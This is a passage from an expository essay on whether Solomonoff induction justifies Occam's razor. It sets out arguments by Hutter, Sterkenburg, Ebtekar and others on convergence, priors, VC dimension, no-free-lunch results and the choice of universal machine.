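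These results show how quickly M learns a simple source, but not that simple sources are common. They therefore support the razor as a policy that does little harm when the world is complex and helps a lot when it is simple.

The promise of a generally good method seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learning algorithms perform equally badly when averaged over all possible data sets. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that this average treats random data as just as likely as structured data, which they find absurd for the real world. They note, for example, that compressors that look for repeated shapes at different scales work particularly well on pictures of natural scenery. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that a free lunch does exist under a non-uniform prior inspired by the razor. This result depends on accepting such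 a prior, and Rathmanner and Hutter's reason for accepting it is that experience has shown the world to be structured.

### A version from LessWrong

*Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the case as a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants a justification of the razor as firm as the usual one for the axioms of probability, which is that anyone who violates them will accept bets that are certain to lose money.

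Bob answers that the universe only has to behave as if it were computable, and nobody has to believe that a Turing machine is running it. When Alice suggests that physics may be uncomputable, Bob starts to say that one should prefer the simplest model, then notices that this would be circular. He later gives a better reply, which is that even if the ultimate laws are uncomputable, many natural processes are at least approximately computable, including gravity, the motion of molecules and heredity in Gregor Mendel's peas.

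Alice accepts that the razor is "in some sense justified" for these processes, but not for the ultimate laws of physics. She also doubts that it is always the best rule in practice, where data are noisy and incomplete. Her conclusion is more modest than Li and Vitányi's, and it depends on evidence about particular processes instead of an assumption about the whole universe.

One commenter on the post goes further and, with the padding argument in mind, calls Solomonoff induction "a proof that weighting by simplicity is justified, given certain premises". Other commenters reply that the method would work just as well with different weights.

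### How much of the problem of induction the advocates claim to have solved

Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that Solomonoff induction "solves the problem of inductive inference" in the same sense that classical logic solves the problem of how to reason deductively. Logic does not show that anyone's axioms are true, so the claim is more modest than it first sounds. Vitányi and Li call the theory "perfect", but the quotation marks are theirs. *Inductive Reasoning* (Li and Vitányi, 2019), from a later edition of the textbook, defines inductive reasoning as reassigning a probability to a law after observing particular instances. On this definition, success does not require proving any law with certainty.

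The advocates also claim to have solved a problem with confirming general laws. Under Laplace's rule, someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, gives only about one chance in a thousand that the next million will all be black. The probability that every future raven will be black is zero, however many black ones have appeared. Hutter shows that this happens because the prior spreads its weight evenly over all proportions of black ravens and leaves none for exactly 100%. If half the prior weight goes to "all ravens are black", the probability of that law after 1,000 black ravens is 1,001/1,002. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable proportion, and most to simple ones such as 0, 1/2 and 1.

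Rathmanner and Hutter extend this result beyond independent draws. If a computable source never produces a non-black raven, M's probability that none will ever appear approaches 1. M can therefore assign high probability to a law about observations, even though it may never identify the program that produces them.

Defenders of this view can also answer Hume's objection that induction assumes the future will resemble the past. Hutter's bound on future errors does not depend on that assumption. If a coming change takes 500 bits to describe even to someone who knows the past, those bits count towards the bound, which remains finite as long as the source is computable.

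Advocates acknowledge several limits. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that induction gives no certainty about any generalisation. They argue, without a full proof, that the theory resolves the raven paradox, the puzzle of why a white shoe should barely confirm that all ravens are black. Hutter lists as problems the prediction of short sequences, the unknown constants in the results, the dependence on the choice of universal machine, and the fact that no program can compute M. He and Rathmanner recommend treating the method as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate, as Solomonoff did in 1997.

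## The charge that the theorems rest on universality, not simplicity

Sterkenburg accepts that Solomonoff's forecasts converge whenever the source is computable, but he denies that the preference for short programs makes them converge. In his 2016 paper, he argues that the guarantee of convergence comes from the range of hypotheses in the mixture, and that every Bayesian forecaster has the same kind of guarantee for the hypotheses it includes.

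### Convergence for any list of hypotheses

The proof of the 1978 theorem relies only on dominance and on the fact that no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. Both hold for any mixture that gives the true source μ a positive weight, whether or not a program could compute μ. The proof therefore establishes a more general theorem, which statisticians call Bayesian consistency. Suppose a forecaster lists hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … and gives them positive weights that sum to at most 1. If the data come from a source μ on the list, the mixture's total expected excess loss is again at most −log₂ w(μ), and its forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

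The hypotheses only have to be countable, which means one can number them. They need not be simple or computable, and the weights can follow any pattern. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter derives the convergence without Solomonoff's proof, using a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, two years before Solomonoff's main papers.

The advocates' own presentations have the same structure. Hutter first proves his error bounds for an arbitrary countable class with arbitrary positive weights, and only afterwards discusses which class and weights to choose. He adds that any predictor with a lower expected loss than such a mixture on one source in the class has a higher expected loss on another. This too holds for every choice of positive weights.

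### Three hypotheses and two priors

Three hypotheses are enough to show the effect of the weights. They are "always 1", "the switch" (ten 1s, then 0s forever) and "fair coin". One forecaster, Ann, gives "always 1" half of the weight and divides the rest equally between the other two. Another, Ben, gives "always 1" a weight of 1/1,024 and considers the switch 511 times as probable, which reverses the usual preference for the simpler pattern. Both then see only 1s.

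| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "always 1" | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| Weight of the switch | 1/4 | 511/1,024 |
| Weight of "fair coin" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability given to a 1 at step 11 | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| Probability given to a 1 at step 12 | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| Probability given to a 1 at step 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| Total loss after 10 steps | 0.4 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Total loss after 20 steps | 1.0 bits | 10.0 bits |

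Ben makes his one serious mistake at step 11, where he is almost sure that the 0s will begin. The 1 that appears instead adds 8.7 bits to his loss, but it also rules out the switch. The only remaining alternative to "always 1" is then the coin, whose credibility relative to "always 1" halves at every step. Both forecasts converge to certainty, and however long the 1s continue, Ann's total loss never exceeds 1 bit and Ben's never exceeds 10, as the theorem guarantees for weights of 1/2 and 1/1,024.

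If the data had been ten 1s followed by 0s, Ben would have done better, with a total loss of about 1 bit compared with Ann's 2.

A third forecaster, Cara, leaves out "always 1" and divides the weight between the switch and the coin. After eleven 1s, only the coin remains. From then on, she gives each 1 a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit at every step. Over a million 1s, she loses about a million bits, and no other division of the weight between her two hypotheses would have prevented this. Ben loses about nine bits more than Ann because he prefers the more complicated pattern, but Cara's losses grow without limit because she left out the true hypothesis.

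### How weights correspond to programs

Solomonoff's original definition, however, uses a universal machine with random input, not a list of weighted hypotheses. Sterkenburg therefore needs a way to translate one definition into the other. Researchers had long known that the two kinds of prior agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two definitions produce exactly the same set of priors.

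The proof that every universal machine corresponds to a set of weights is short. Each program for a universal machine begins with the code for some other machine, so we can group the programs that output x by that code. If a code is l bits long, the programs that begin with it contribute 2⁻ˡ times the probability that the corresponding machine outputs x. The sum of these contributions is a weighted sum over all machines, with weight 2⁻ˡ for a machine whose code is l bits long.

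The proof also works in reverse. Given any list of weights, we write each one as a sum of powers of 1/2, for example 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8. A hypothesis with weight 3/8 then gets two codes, one of 2 bits and one of 3 bits. Because the weights total at most 1, we can choose the codes so that none is the beginning of another. A machine that reads a code and then simulates the corresponding hypothesis produces exactly the original mixture. The construction requires only that a program can approximate the weights from below.

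For example, a machine fed with coin flips can produce Ben's probabilities exactly. If the first bit is 0, the machine copies the rest of its input. If the input starts with ten 1s, it writes 1s forever. In all other cases it writes ten 1s and then 0s. On this machine the switch has a 2-bit program, 10, while the shortest program for "always 1" has ten bits. Ben can therefore say that he, too, prefers hypotheses with short programs. His machine isn't universal, but Wood and colleagues' construction yields universal machines that rank the two hypotheses as he does, so the interpretation in terms of program length also depends on which universal machine one chooses.

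Sterkenburg compares this result to one that Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 about predictors that ignore the order of the data. Laplace's rule, for example, gives 110, 101 and 011 the same probability, 1/12. De Finetti showed that every predictor of this kind is equivalent to a mixture over coins with different biases. Someone who uses Laplace's rule therefore makes an inductive assumption, even though the rule doesn't mention coins. Because of this assumption, the rule still gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each after they have alternated for a hundred steps.

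In the same way, Wood and colleagues' theorem identifies the inductive assumption of Solomonoff's predictors. These predictors give positive weight to all lower semicomputable semimeasures and to nothing else. Sterkenburg calls these hypotheses "effective", and for sources that never stop producing data, effective means computable. Solomonoff's predictors are thus the Bayesian mixtures over all effective hypotheses with effective weights.

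### The argument restated

Sterkenburg can now replace each premise of the argument for vindication with an equivalent one. The premise that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity becomes the premise that they assume an effective source. The premise that they are reliable in essentially every case becomes the premise that they are reliable if the source is effective, since this is what the theorem proves. The restated argument is:

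1. Solomonoff's predictors are the Bayesian mixtures that assume an effective source.
2. These mixtures are reliable if the source is effective.
3. Therefore, predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective.

Sterkenburg writes, "We got out what we put in, after all." One could say the same of Laplace's rule. Forecasters who assume a coin with an unknown bias will converge to the right probabilities if the data come from such a coin. That result is useful, but it isn't evidence that processes in the world tend to behave like coins.

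The original argument seemed to connect two different things, a preference for short programs and success at finding the truth, but after the translation the same assumption appears on both sides. Sterkenburg (2018) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Universal Prediction*, that defenders cannot avoid this problem by replacing reliability with optimality. The conclusion then becomes that a predictor that combines all effective predictors does about as well as any effective predictor, which also says nothing about simplicity.

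### Replacing the coin flips

Program length enters Solomonoff's definition through the fair coin flips, which make shorter inputs more probable. Sterkenburg (2015) proved in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* that any computable source of random bits can replace the fair flips, as long as it is continuous, which means that it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. For each universal machine fed with fair flips, another universal machine produces exactly the same prior when it reads bits from the replacement source. The 2026 chapter includes this result in the representation theorem itself.

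Suppose the input comes from a coin that shows 1 three times in four. The input 111 then has probability 27/64, while the single bit 0 has only 16/64, so a longer input can be more probable than a shorter one. But a machine can read the biased flips in pairs, treating 01 as a 0 and 10 as a 1 and skipping 00 and 11. Since 01 and 10 are equally probable, the resulting bits are fair, and the machine can pass them to the original machine. The outputs then have the same probabilities as when the original machine received fair coin flips. Sterkenburg's general proof uses a different construction, because he must also ensure that the new machine is universal.

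Even with fair flips, high probability does not require a short program. Ben's machine could read ten more bits after the ten 1s, ignore them, and then start writing. "Always 1" would then have 1,024 programs of 20 bits instead of one of 10 bits, and its weight would still be 1/1,024. Sterkenburg proved that, for any Solomonoff prior, some non-universal machine produces it from fair flips in this way, with no fixed limit on how many bits longer its shortest programs can be than the universal machine's.

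He concludes that the link to Occam's razor may be an artefact of one way of writing the definition. He draws the same conclusion about the principle of indifference, which undermines Rathmanner and Hutter's padding argument. With the biased coin, inputs of the same length are not equally probable, yet the predictors are the same.

This result is less damaging to the razor than it may seem, because redescribing Solomonoff's predictors does not change the probabilities they assign. Levin's inequality holds however we write M, so M gives a high probability to data with a short program on the universal machine that defines it. The theorem shows only that we cannot derive this preference for short programs from indifference about inputs, because a different choice of random input would have served equally well.

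### Whether the weights explain the success

Defenders can reply that the weights matter because they determine the error bound. Ann loses at most 1 bit on a run of 1s, while Ben may lose 10. The version of dominance in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* implies that simple sources also have small bounds in the full theory.

The reply is correct about the bounds, but every prior has small bounds for the hypotheses it favours. Ben, for example, learns the switch with less loss than Ann does. Giving simple hypotheses the most weight lets the forecaster learn them fastest, but the same would be true of any other hypotheses given that weight. To show that simple hypotheses deserve it, we would need a further premise, such as that simple sources are more common or that errors about them matter more.

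Sterkenburg also rejects Hutter's claim that weights of the form 2^(−K(ν)) are the best. He calls this optimality "meaningless", because the same predictor can have many different sets of weights. Suppose Ben replaces the coin on his list with a compound hypothesis, "toss a coin once, then print only 1s if it lands heads, and toss again for every bit if it lands tails". He gives it the coin's weight of 1/2. His list still gives "always 1" a weight of 1/1,024, which suggests a bound of 10 bits. But half of the compound hypothesis's weight also belongs to "always 1". Splitting the compound hypothesis into its two parts leaves Ben's forecasts unchanged, but it raises the total weight of "always 1" to 257/1,024 and lowers the bound to just under 2 bits.

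The list of all effective hypotheses contains many such compounds, including the mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)). By splitting up that mixture, Sterkenburg shows that every Solomonoff predictor has a description in which its weights are at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K(ν)). Each predictor also has descriptions with weights that a program can calculate exactly, which is impossible for the complexity-based weights. Hutter's choice therefore doesn't single out any predictor as better than the rest.

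A defender could use this result to argue that anyone who includes all effective hypotheses ends up with a preference for short programs, because every Solomonoff predictor has complexity-based weights under some description. This is true in a limited sense. Sterkenburg points out that any two Solomonoff predictors give each other positive weight, since each is itself an effective hypothesis. Each therefore gives all data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. But that fraction can be arbitrarily small. A universal predictor can favor the switch over "always 1" by a factor of 511, or of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so its preference for programs that are short on a standard machine may have no visible effect on any data set that people will ever collect.

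Including every effective hypothesis leads both to convergence and to this loose preference for short programs, so neither produces the other. Wood and colleagues give an example of a prior with dominance that doesn't meet the definition in terms of programs. Because M is a semimeasure, its probabilities for a first 0 and a first 1 add to less than 1. Their prior sets both to 1/2 and halves M's probability for every longer sequence. No universal machine fed with coin flips produces this prior. Yet its total loss is never more than one bit above M's, so it converges wherever M does.

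The modified prior is so close to M that it shares almost all of M's preferences, and Sterkenburg perhaps makes too much of it in his thesis when he cites such cases to show that the simplicity bias is unnecessary. The example does confirm that the convergence proof uses only dominance. Wood and colleagues, including Hutter, make the same point and ask whether the additional properties of Solomonoff's priors benefit prediction. Sterkenburg answered in 2026 that universal dominance makes these predictors reliable, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

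Sterkenburg argues that finding a privileged universal machine, one whose short programs correspond to what scientists call simple, would not be enough to support the razor. The convergence theorem applies equally to the predictors of every universal machine, including those that favour strange hypotheses. A defender would also need a new theorem showing that the privileged machine's predictors are more reliable than the others.

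### Whether effectiveness is itself a kind of simplicity

The restated argument depends on the assumption that the source is effective, and one could try to read this assumption as a form of the razor. An effective source has a program of finite length, while most conceivable sources have none. On this reading, assuming effectiveness means assuming that the world is at least simple enough for a finite program to describe.

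Sterkenburg allows this reading only in a weak sense. Every inductive assumption rules out some possibilities, so one can call any of them an assumption of simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff's approach, concede something similar. They write that simplicity seems to be "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have", and they base their own defence on a different notion. According to Sterkenburg, showing that effectiveness deserves the name more than other assumptions do would take a new argument. Even that argument would not connect simplicity to reliability. Bayesian consistency holds for every countable class, so forecasters who assume something else are just as reliable when their own assumption is true.

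A more basic problem with this reading is that the assumption of effectiveness gives no reason to prefer any of the hypotheses that people use Occam's razor to choose between. A parabola and a polynomial of degree 19 both have finite programs, and so do "always 1" and the switch. The assumption doesn't even imply that the data have a short description, since a fair coin is an effective source too.

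Calling effectiveness a kind of simplicity would also defeat the purpose of the argument. Much of its appeal was that it seemed to give a reason to prefer simple hypotheses without assuming that the world is simple. The theorem is about simplicity only if effectiveness is a kind of simplicity, and in that case, as Sterkenburg observes in his thesis, it depends on the assumption that the world is simple.

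### Which kind of presupposition remains

It may seem strange to complain that a theorem only gives back what one put in, since this is true of every valid proof. Sterkenburg's thesis responds by quoting the statistician Sandy Zabell, who wrote that all mathematics is "essentially tautologous" but can still "translate certain assumptions into others more palatable". A conditional result can therefore persuade someone who finds its condition easier to accept than its conclusion. Zabell was discussing predictors that ignore the order of the data. Some people are reluctant to assume that a coin has an objective but unknown bias, yet readily agree that the order of the tosses is irrelevant. De Finetti's theorem shows them that they can reason as if they had assumed the bias.

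The convergence theorem can do the same for someone who accepts that the world is computable but doubts that it is simple. But it gives her no reason to rank hypotheses by simplicity, because it also guarantees that her forecasts will converge if she includes every computable hypothesis and ranks the switch far above "always 1", as Ben does.

The theorem is therefore not circular in the most direct sense, since none of its premises states that simple hypotheses are more probable or that the source is simple, and its proof doesn't use the razor as a rule of inference. The remaining complaint is the one Strawson made about attempts to justify induction by probability theory. The theorem is valid, but it applies to the world only if the source of the data is computable, and that assumption needs separate support.

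Even with that support, the theorem would justify including all computable hypotheses, not preferring the simple ones. Advocates introduce that preference separately, when they choose the weights or the machine. Anyone defending the razor itself must justify that choice by something other than convergence.

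## Whether counting forces every prior to favour simple hypotheses

A defender of Occam's razor can answer that a preference for simple hypotheses needs no justification because it is unavoidable. A prior has to divide a total probability of 1 among infinitely many computable hypotheses. Only a few of these are simple, so on this view anyone who considers them all has to give nearly all the complex ones very little weight.

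### Why the weights must shrink

If the weights total at most 1, no more than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or more. A similar limit applies to any other positive weight, so the weights in any infinite list of hypotheses must shrink towards zero, however the forecaster chooses them.

The weights in a prior sum to at most 1, so at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of at least 0.001. One of these has the longest program, and every hypothesis with a longer program must have a weight below 0.001. The same reasoning works for any other positive threshold. A forecaster therefore can't treat all computable hypotheses as equally probable, or make them more and more probable as they become more complex.

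Hutter's comparison of the universal weights 2^(−K(ν)) with other priors makes this more precise. If a program of c bits approximates some other set of weights w from below, the program and a codeword of about −log₂ w(ν) bits together describe ν. It follows that, up to a constant factor,

w(ν) ≤ 2^c · 2^(−K(ν))

The universal weights dominate every lower semicomputable choice of weights. For example, if a 200-bit program generates one such choice, a hypothesis whose shortest program has 1,000 bits can't have a weight much above 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ under it.

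### What the weights can still do

A prior can nevertheless give half its weight to one hypothesis with a million-bit program and divide the other half as M does. Its weights still total at most 1 and shrink along every list. The inequality also allows this prior, because any program for its weights has to specify the favoured hypothesis, so c is about a million and the upper limit on that hypothesis's weight is no longer small. To exclude such priors, we would have to assume that the prior itself has a short description, which is again a preference for simplicity, applied to priors instead of hypotheses.

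We also can't rule out this prior on the grounds that it predicts badly. It gives any data sequence at least half the probability that M gives it, so its total loss never exceeds M's by more than 1 bit.

Counting also doesn't determine which of two rival hypotheses should have more weight. Suppose each hypothesis on an infinite list has a longer program than the one before, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we swap the weights of the first two hypotheses, then those of the third and fourth, and so on, the total stays the same and the weights still shrink towards zero. But in each of these infinitely many pairs, the more complex hypothesis is now twice as probable as the simpler one.

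Scientists usually apply the razor to a few rivals, such as a parabola and a polynomial of degree 19. With a finite number of hypotheses, the weights don't have to shrink. With an infinite number, they must eventually shrink towards zero, whether the hypotheses are listed in order of complexity or at random. The counting argument therefore shows that no prior can favour every hypothesis, which is much weaker than showing that every prior favours the simpler of two rivals.

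### Small classes in learning theory

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical framework for machine learning, contains a similar argument. In its basic setting, a method uses labelled examples to choose a classifier, a rule that sorts things into two groups, such as pictures with and without a cat. The theory assumes that the training examples and all new cases are independent draws from the same unknown source. The main danger is overfitting, which means choosing a classifier that does much better on the training examples than it will on new cases.

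A classifier that gets at least 10% of new cases wrong has at most a 0.9²⁰⁰ chance, or about 7 in ten billion, of labelling 200 training examples correctly. Fewer than 2²⁰ classifiers, or about a million, have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so the chance that any classifier that inaccurate among them labels all 200 examples correctly is less than 1 in 1,000. Someone who decides in advance to consider only these short classifiers, and accepts one only if it labels every example correctly, will rarely end up with an inaccurate one.

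In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved a more general result of this kind, which also requires the learning method to run efficiently. They concluded that the razor "produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2023, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*).

However, the calculation depends on the number of classifiers, not on the length of their descriptions. Judea Pearl had already noticed this in 1978, while studying the link between the simplicity and the credibility of hypotheses. He wrote that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

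In 2020, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this point to object to Blumer and colleagues. He described an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small class of complex hypotheses, and derived a parallel guarantee for it. In the example above, if we decided in advance to consider a million classifiers that each take at least 1,000 bits to describe, the chance of accepting a bad one would still be less than 1 in 1,000. There are few short descriptions, so a class of hypotheses with short descriptions has to be small, but a small class doesn't have to contain any simple hypotheses.

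### Sterkenburg's qualified defence

Sterkenburg argues that learning theory gives a reason to prefer simple classes of hypotheses, where a class is simple if it can fit few patterns. He accepts that it gives no reason to prefer simple individual hypotheses.

He measures this with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which the class contains a classifier for every possible labelling. Straight lines in a plane, for example, have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen ways. The measure doesn't depend on how we describe the individual hypotheses. It can also conflict with other ideas of simplicity. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because any number of points can be placed so that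 every labelling is fitted by some value of α. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the theory, took the razor to favour the fewest adjustable numbers, and suggested in 1998 that statistics should perhaps discard it.

The central theorem of statistical learning theory states that a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that, with enough examples, a method will probably choose a classifier almost as good as the best one in the class, whatever the source of the data. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, apart from a term for the desired confidence. A learner who wants this guarantee therefore has a reason to express her assumptions as a simple class, meaning one with a low VC dimension, and the argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

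But the guarantee compares the chosen classifier only with others in the class. Sterkenburg's sequel, also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the example of an underwater camera that counts sea bass. A program has to recognise the fish from the size of the main object in each picture and the picture's brightness. It needs fewer pictures to find nearly the best straight line for separating sea bass from other objects than to find nearly the best quadratic curve. But if no straight line separates them well, even the best line will make many mistakes. Simplifying the class without limit would leave a single classifier, and then there would be nothing to learn. Sterkenburg therefore recommends simplicity only as far as the learner's knowledge of the problem allows.

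The sequel extends the argument to a method that searches many classes at once. The method gives each class a weight, and the weights again total at most 1. It picks the classifier that minimises its training error plus a penalty, which is larger for classes with a high VC dimension or a low weight. If every class contains only one classifier, all the VC dimensions are zero and the penalty depends only on the weights. The guarantee holds for any choice of weights, including one that favours long descriptions.

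Ebtekar and colleagues give a short proof that the VC dimension does not depend on what the individual hypotheses are like. They start with any class of classifiers and any fixed pattern of labels, however irregular, and reverse each classifier's answers wherever the pattern has a 1. If the original class could produce all eight labellings of three points, the new class can too, because the reversal only rearranges them. Starting with straight lines therefore gives a class of highly irregular classifiers with a VC dimension of 3.

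Sterkenburg's argument justifies limiting the range of patterns one is prepared to fit, but not the choice of which patterns to include. By his measure, a class containing only "always 1" is as simple as a class containing only "ten 1s, then all 0s". He suggests that small classes and simple hypotheses often go together because complex objects outnumber simple ones on most measures of complexity, so a class defined by a higher level of complexity will usually be larger. He regards this as a possible explanation of why preferring simple hypotheses often seems to work, but not as a justification for preferring them.

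### Two functions through the same three points

The puzzle with numbers from 0 to 18, in which a function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, shows how little the size of a class settles. Ebtekar and colleagues compare two functions that fit these observations:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

All arithmetic here is modulo 19, meaning we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product in f₂ is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the two functions agree there. But at 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9.

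One might dismiss f₂ because it comes from a large class. Of the 19⁴ (130,321) polynomials of degree 3 or less, exactly 19 fit the three observations. We get these by multiplying the product in f₂ by each number from 0 to 18. Their values at 0 are all different, so each of the 19 possible answers comes from exactly one of them. A learner who allows all polynomials of degree 3 or less and gives them equal weight therefore learns nothing about f(0) from the observations.

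The function f₁ also belongs to the much smaller class of straight lines, ax + b, which has only 19², or 361, members. Just one of them fits the observations, and it predicts 0. But f₂ belongs to an equally small class, the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and the only member of that class that fits the observations predicts 9.

| | Straight lines | Cubics beginning x³ − 4x² |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the class | 361 | 361 |
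| Functions that fit all three points | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction for f(0) | 0 | 9 |

The fit is equally impressive in both cases, because each class can match only 361 of the 19³, or 6,859, possible combinations of values for three inputs, which is one in 19.

Learning theory's guarantees apply only to classes chosen before seeing the data, so they don't cover the second class here, because its first two terms come from a function built to fit the data. But a learner could have chosen that class in advance, and she would then have had the same guarantee as someone who chose straight lines. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why almost everyone would have chosen the lines.

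The choice matters a great deal. If the true function is f₁, no member of the second class agrees with it at more than three of the 19 inputs, because their difference is a cubic, which has at most three zeros. The same is true of the straight lines if the true function is f₂. Degree is also an unreliable sign of simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that equals 0 for inputs 0 through 9 and 10 for inputs 10 through 18. This function is easy to describe, but any polynomial that matches it has degree at least 10, because it is zero at ten inputs.

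### Why past success cannot be the root of the preference

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this difficulty. In Ebtekar and colleagues' version, a function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen its values at m of them. k^(n − m) functions fit these observations. At any input the learner hasn't seen, equal numbers of these functions give each of the k values.

The counting argument still applies when hypotheses are tested on further data. Suppose a learner facing the modulo-19 puzzle picks functions at random from those that fit, and keeps trying until one also gives the right values at three new inputs. About one function in 6,859 passes this test, so she will eventually find one. The function she finds still has only one chance in 19 of being right at each of the other 13 inputs.

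In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos used results of this kind to argue against the claim that the simpler of two hypotheses with the same error on the training data is likely to do better on new data. He argued that for every domain where this is true, there is another where the reverse is true. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the real world is structured. Their reply relies on experience, which seems to show that simple hypotheses have succeeded repeatedly.

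Ebtekar and colleagues' second theorem concerns this appeal to experience. It considers a series of learning problems and generously assumes that the learner discovers the whole function each time. After any number of problems, each possible function is the solution to the next problem in an equal share of the ways the series could continue. They prove this by numbering the functions, which lets them treat the series as a single function from each problem to the number of its solution. The earlier count then applies to that function.

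Suppose a learner has solved 1,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 18, and the answer was a straight line every time. The next problem has 19¹⁹ possible functions, or about 2 × 10²⁴, and only 361 of them are straight lines. The series can continue with f₂ in as many ways as with f₁. If all continuations were equally probable, the chance of another straight line would be less than one in 10²¹, just as it was before the first problem.

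Most people would still expect another straight line, preferring "always a straight line" to "a straight line for 1,000 problems, then a cubic", although the record fits both. This preference applies Occam's razor to the series of problems instead of to a single problem, so the argument from past success relies on the rule it defends.

Experience can still strengthen a preference that someone already has. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that every function in the series is a randomly chosen straight line and that every function is chosen at random from all 19¹⁹. If she then sees one straight line, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis increase by a factor of 19¹⁷, or more than 10²¹, and she will confidently expect the next function to be a straight line too. But she could learn this only because her prior gave half its weight to series made up entirely of straight lines, which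 are a minute fraction of all possible series.

Sterkenburg can accept this result because his defence concerns how a learner should proceed from what she already believes. Like Charles Sanders Peirce and later pragmatists, he doesn't require her to justify all her beliefs from nothing. Justifying the starting point requires something other than a record of success, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring predictors that are accessible to us over those that are simple in some absolute sense.

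## How much depends on the choice of universal machine

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program, so a hypothesis that is simple on one universal machine may be complicated on another. Advocates of Solomonoff's theory usually answer with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis can differ between two universal machines.

### The invariance theorem

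Let U and V be universal machines, and suppose that a translator of c bits makes U behave exactly like V from then on. If the shortest program for some data x has 300 bits on V, then the translator followed by that program produces the same data on U and has c + 300 bits. U may have a shorter program for x, but its shortest can't be longer than this. For all data x, therefore,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

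where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer translator. Neither translator depends on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with the programming languages LISP and Python, where the translator is an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs in the other.

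The proof works only if the program itself stays the same length after translation. The lecture notes mention a machine that can imitate every other machine but needs its programs written as long rows of 1s, so a 20-bit program could take a million symbols or more. The theorem fails for such machines, and the usual definition of a universal machine excludes them.

By dominance, the universal prior based on U assigns any data sequence at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the prior based on V assigns it, so its total loss is at most c bits higher than that of the prior based on V.

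### What a 1,000-bit translator allows

A 1,000-bit translator is only about 125 typed characters long, yet it allows one machine to assign some data 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that the other does.

Suppose the data consist of 100 bits. A forecaster who ignores the data and gives every bit a probability of 1/2 loses 100 bits. A guarantee that U's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than V's is then worthless, because U's predictor could meet it and still do much worse than this forecaster.

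100-bit datasets also differ in simplicity by much less than 1,000 bits. On any one machine, a program can contain the 100 bits and an instruction to print them. If the instruction takes 20 bits, every such dataset has a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁰, so the simplest is at most 2¹²⁰ times as probable as the most complex. A factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is enough to reverse any of these comparisons.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller gives an extreme example. He takes a natural universal machine and a string of a million coin flips, to which the machine almost certainly assigns a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a bad machine that prints this string if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise runs the natural machine on the rest of its input. The bad machine assigns the string a probability above 1/2, but it is still universal because putting a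 1 in front of any program makes it simulate the natural machine.

Kolmogorov recognized in 1965 that complexity depends on the choice of machine. In a passage that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes, he supposed that "reasonable" machines would disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a novel with millions of characters, but people often apply Occam's razor to far less data, such as a dozen measurements. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, describes the choice of machine as a fundamental problem for such sequences, since every sequence has the lowest possible complexity on some machine.

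### Growing data and fixed data

The theorem is most useful when we fix both machines first and then let the data grow. If each translator is 1,000 bits long, the two predictors' average losses per symbol differ by at most 10 bits after 100 symbols and at most 0.001 bits after a million. Sterkenburg makes the same point about complexity, noting that the sequence's complexities per symbol on the two machines approach each other as the sequence grows.

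The forecasts usually converge too. Sven Neth calls this the convergence reply in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to them once we rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. Each prior then assigns probability 1 to their largest disagreement about any future event shrinking to zero. But Sterkenburg notes that every pair of these predictors disagrees forever on some sequences.

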